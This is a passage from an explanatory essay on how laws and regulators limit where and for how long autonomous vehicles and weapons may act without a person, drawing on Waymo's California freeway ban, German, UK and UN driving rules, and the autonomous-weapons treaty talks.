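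On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the order covers Waymo's permit for driverless testing as well as its commercial service.

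The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars stayed in service on ordinary streets, and it kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. A spokesperson told Potter that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents".

The cars themselves had to decide within seconds whether to enter a closed lane. Remote help is usually too slow to correct that decision, since a car at 65 mph travels 145 metres in the five seconds an agent might need to answer.

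The DMV instead used its long-horizon authority over where the cars may drive and banned them from freeways. A rule against entering work zones would have depended on the cars recognising work zones, which they had failed to do. The freeway ban is crude but reliable because it requires only a map, and it took effect without anyone having to understand the software fault.

The order stopped the errors on freeways but did not make the cars better at detecting closures. Waymo's cars still drive on city streets, which also have roadworks, though usually at lower speeds. The order also sends passengers onto slower routes with more junctions, where they face other risks. Waymo's crash comparison can't show whether its freeway service was safe, because the human figures exclude freeways.

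Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In mid-November the order was still in force, and the department had not set a date for a decision.

### Repairs in opposite directions

| Case | Disputed decision | Who made it in practice | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Whether to brake hard | The operator, during the one-second pause | Car brakes at once, and a second person watches |
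| Blackout | Whether to cross a dark junction | Often a remote agent | Cars decide more often by themselves |
| School bus | Whether to pass the bus | The agent, once the car had asked | No repair yet known for wrong answers |
| Freeways | Whether to enter a closed lane | The car | Cars lose access to the road |

Uber and Waymo both gave the machine more authority after a person responded too slowly, while California took authority away after the machine made a bad decision. These cases don't support a general rule in favour of either human control or autonomy, because the first would have made the blackout worse and the second would not have kept the cars out of the work zones.

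The repairs can also conflict. If Waymo's cars request help less often, they will get stuck less when agents are busy, but agents will have fewer chances to catch mistakes. That trade is probably worthwhile at dark signals, which the cars handle well. It would be a poor one for school buses unless the cars' judgement has improved, because the Austin car would have had to interpret the lights without an agent's help.

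In all four cases, the people who set the limits had some warning. Uber had caught operators using phones, San Francisco's dispatchers had struggled to reach Waymo in June, and both the school-bus and freeway incidents continued after a recall. The long-horizon decision-makers could have reduced the cars' authority earlier or given the person on call more support. But the important warnings are easier to pick out afterwards. Companies presumably receive many similar ones that lead to nothing and don't appear in accident reports.

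### Why these cases don't give rates

Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if we ignore that the case attracted attention because someone died, one death in 50,000 trips is compatible with a true rate between about one in 9,000 and one in two million. The software also changed during that time, so the trips didn't all test the same system.

We can't calculate failure rates for the other three cases because the necessary totals aren't public. For school buses, we would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met. People often pass stopped school buses illegally too. School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that put violations at about 39.3 million, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin. But without the number of encounters for each group, we can't tell whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than human drivers. Likewise,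 more than a dozen entries into work zones could be a small or large share of the closures the cars met. Dividing the 1,593 stops in San Francisco by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because many of the stops may have been unrelated to dark signals.

Successes are also much harder to observe than failures, because nobody investigates when an agent correctly tells a car to stay behind a bus. Which failures become public depends on who was watching. San Francisco's staff say they recorded too few because they were busy with the emergency, while the Austin school bus carried cameras that film vehicles passing it illegally. If a robotaxi takes equally bad advice at an ordinary junction and nobody is hurt, the only record may be in the company's own logs.

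## Rules on how long and where a machine may act alone

Under most law on autonomous machines, people keep the long-term decisions by fixing in advance the place, time, task and conditions within which the machine decides alone. For example, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, and nobody had to supervise individual lane changes to enforce the order. Many rules also name someone who must respond when the machine reaches the limits of its permission.

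These rules show what authorities have agreed to, but they are not evidence that the limits work, because a rule can stay in force for years without anyone testing the number of seconds it specifies.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed cars without a driver since 2021, but only in operating areas that the responsible state authority has approved, according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. Each car also needs a technical supervisor, a person who can enable manoeuvres or deactivate the car from outside (Library of Congress, 2021).

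Under the central provision of the Road Traffic Act, quoted in Fischer (2025), a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal risk condition and propose possible manoeuvres to the supervisor. For example, if a broken-down van blocks the lane beside a solid white line, the car stops, proposes to cross the line and waits for approval. It must also check the approved manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. The car therefore controls short-term planning throughout, while a person decides whether it may break a traffic rule.

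The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the supervisor as "not a substitute for the driver". Supervisors needn't watch constantly, but the car must be able to alert them when they have to approve a manoeuvre or switch off the driving function. In CMS's summary, the supervisor monitors the vehicle, which sounds more demanding. The ministry's account fits the procedure better. The difference matters because a supervisor who had to watch constantly could oversee only one car.

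Because the car stops before it signals for human help, a slow response shouldn't cause a crash. But the stopped car could block an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco.

### How much warning a driver gets

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins its stopping manoeuvre, unless a severe failure forces it to start sooner.

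The ten seconds mainly require the car to keep driving safely for that long. At 130 kilometres an hour it covers 361 metres in that time, and stopping at the regulation's normal limit of 4 metres per second squared takes another 163 metres. A car that detects a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead can't wait ten seconds, so the regulation requires it to brake by itself. Drivers get the full warning only for less urgent events, such as the end of the motorway.

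Ten seconds is well above the 2.72-second average that Zhang and colleagues found, but below the 15 seconds that one group of researchers recommended. The regulation sets what carmakers must provide, but it does not establish how many drivers will understand the road situation within ten seconds.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "transition demand" as a demand that the person in the car "assume control of the vehicle by the end of a period of time". The definition doesn't set the length of that period, so the government can require different periods for different vehicles.

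Each authorisation must also specify the locations and circumstances for which the vehicle passes the self-driving test (39 Essex Chambers, *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). It must state whether the vehicle needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could control it but isn't doing so. A licensed operator oversees vehicles that don't need one, and regulations under the Act may require the operator to meet the conditions of its licence. The operator-licensing section did not take effect when the Act received Royal Assent in 2024.

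### The new UN regulation

According to Gasparinetti, the German legislature acted in 2017 and 2021 partly because international rules left a gap. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems to fill that gap. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the rules are based on a safety management system and a safety case, in which the manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that countries will share one method of validation.

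The regulation, provisionally No. 185, was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of being notified, so it can enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest. It covers buses and lorries as well as cars. Shortly before the vote, experts were still amending the requirements for what a vehicle does when it can't continue driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

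A safety case suits machines that differ widely, since no single number fits both a shuttle and a 40-tonne lorry. But it is harder for inspectors to check than a ten-second rule, because they have to judge the manufacturer's argument.

### California's clocks

California's rules of April 2026 set time limits for some of the company's duties. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also send an electronic order that closes an area to driverless vehicles. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that fleets must leave the area within two minutes and that companies must provide a manual override.

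The 30-second rule addresses the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout, but answering the phone doesn't move the car. The two-minute rule requires the car to move. At 15 mph a car covers about 800 metres in two minutes, which should clear most fire scenes if the streets are open. But a car stuck behind other stalled cars would break the rule however quickly its operator acted.

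The closure order also changes who controls medium-term planning. An official at the scene can change where all nearby driverless cars may go without approving each car's route or waiting for the company to agree. Over longer periods, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, according to CDLLife.

| Rule | Who must respond | How quickly | Powers |
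|---|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act | Technical supervisor | Without delay, but no number of seconds | Approve a proposed manoeuvre, or deactivate the driving function |
| UN Regulation 157 | Driver | Car waits at least 10 s before it starts to stop, barring severe failure | Take over the driving |
| UK Act, user-in-charge | Person in the vehicle | By the end of the transition period | Take over the driving |
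| UK Act, no user-in-charge | Licensed operator | Depends on regulations and licence conditions | Depends on regulations and licence conditions |
| California | Company staff | 30 s to answer first responders, 2 min to clear a closed area | Direct the fleet out; responders have a manual override |

### Two approaches to weapons

Governments agree much less about the limits for autonomous weapons. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Activation may therefore be the last decision that a person is certain to make.

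The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must also show that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The directive therefore limits duration and area, but the commander sets the limits and there is no maximum. As War on the Rocks points out, the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

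The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put the "appropriate levels" requirement into its draft defence bill, which would turn the department's policy into law.

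The Red Cross wants a treaty to set limits that a commander couldn't waive. The ICRC (2026) would ban weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand or predict, and weapons that target people directly. For the rest, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* proposes these restrictions:

- **Targets:** for instance, only objects that are military by nature.
- **Duration, area and scale:** tight enough for a person to exercise judgement about a specific attack.
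- **Situations:** for instance, only places where no civilians are present.
- **Supervision:** people must be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

The list gives kinds of limit but no figures in hours or kilometres. It is still more demanding than "appropriate" because it ties the size of the limits to a purpose. A permission is too long if nobody could judge the particular attack.

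### The UN talks in late 2026

Countries have discussed such rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the convention's expert group, said states should control the weapons' effects, for example by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.

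On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final report containing elements of a possible agreement. The chair told a preparatory meeting that these include a requirement for human judgement and control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the wording shouldn't require constant direct human control.

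Even the agreed description of an autonomous weapon leaves unclear which machines belong to it. The description covers weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) objects that in a network, one sensor may find the target, another confirm it and a third unit fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. A limit on where a weapon may operate is hard to apply if nobody can say which of these machines is the weapon.

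Support for going further was broad. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October, and that a Peruvian ambassador had proposed 15 days of treaty negotiations in each of the next two years. But the review conference in November could act only by consensus. It fell short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026).

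### When silence stops the machine

A veto works only if a person notices the problem, understands it and gets a signal through in time. Otherwise, the machine carries on. A time limit stops the machine unless somebody renews its permission, so the operation ends if the operator is inattentive or the link breaks.

Suppose a weapon circles for ten hours and, on average, would attack the wrong target once in 200 hours. Without supervision, the risk of a wrongful attack is about 5 per cent. An operator who vetoes nine out of ten mistakes cuts the risk to 0.5 per cent, but it returns to 5 per cent if an enemy jams the link. A half-hour limit keeps the risk at 0.25 per cent with or without the link. But if somebody renews the permission twenty times without checking, the total risk returns to about 5 per cent.

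A time limit also keeps a machine from acting on a person's outdated judgement. If a commander has checked that there are no civilians within three kilometres of a target, a civilian walking at five kilometres an hour couldn't reach it for at least 36 minutes. That check can reasonably support permission to act for half an hour, but not for six hours. Someone driving at 60 kilometres an hour could arrive in three minutes, so the commander would need to set a shorter limit or close the road.

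These limits restrict how long a machine may act alone, whereas the proposals to ban long-term planning agents restrict how far ahead it may plan. A machine under a time limit also needs a safe way to stop. A car that halted on a motorway whenever its half-hour ran out would be a hazard, which may be why the road rules above mostly restrict where a car may drive itself and apply their time limits to the people and companies responsible.

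### Too broad or too tight

A limit on time and area can be so broad that it controls almost nothing. Under the revised US directive, a commander who intended a weapon to hunt tanks across a whole province for a month could satisfy the time-and-area clause, although the law of war would still apply. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version.

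War on the Rocks replies that people exercise judgement when they authorise force, before deployment, and that even conventional weapons lack continuous oversight. This is true of a missile in flight, but a missile usually flies for minutes towards a target that someone chose, while the weapon in the province would choose its own targets for weeks. The comparison therefore supports short time limits better than open-ended ones.

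A road regulator can grant a broad permission and narrow it later, as California's can. This works if the regulator learns of problems quickly, which is doubtful when companies keep their remote-assistance records private.

Limits can also be too tight. Bitkom, a German industry association, asks in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) for one national office to approve operating areas, simpler procedures for extending them and workable rules for supervisors. Bitkom's members have an interest in looser rules, but a company that had to repeat a full approval for every added street would get little use from its cars. In California, Senate Bill 1246 would set ratios of remote operators to cars, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). A ratio of one to ten would require 300 operators on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, more than four times the 70 that Waymo reported.

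Requiring people to supervise every attack could defeat the purpose of a weapon meant to work where an enemy jams communications. This is a strong objection to constant supervision, but it carries little weight against limits on duration, area and targets, because the weapon can follow those without a communications link.

### Blame without power

A law that names a responsible person may leave them with the blame for decisions they could barely influence. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. The Tempe operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no criminal case against Uber. She could have watched the road, but Uber's managers had chosen the one-second pause and removed the second crew member.

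A German supervisor might have less power than she did, because the car chooses which manoeuvres to propose and supplies the images the supervisor relies on, and the supervisor may never have seen the street. Owners must insure the supervisor's liability, which helps pay compensation but doesn't protect the supervisor from a criminal charge.

One remedy is to hold whoever designed or runs the system responsible instead. Under the UK Act, with some exceptions, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives itself. This protection generally ends with the transition period, so if that period is too short, the driver becomes responsible for a situation they haven't yet understood. In California, police can now cite the company for its cars' moving violations. Unlike a remote agent, the company can change the software, though it may treat citations as a cost of doing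 business.

The directive makes the people who authorise or operate weapons responsible for doing so with care and within the law of war. It is fair to hold a commander responsible for an attack only if its likely effects were foreseeable at launch. A weapon that acts alone for half an hour over ground the commander has just checked may meet that condition, but one that acts alone for a month over a province almost certainly doesn't.
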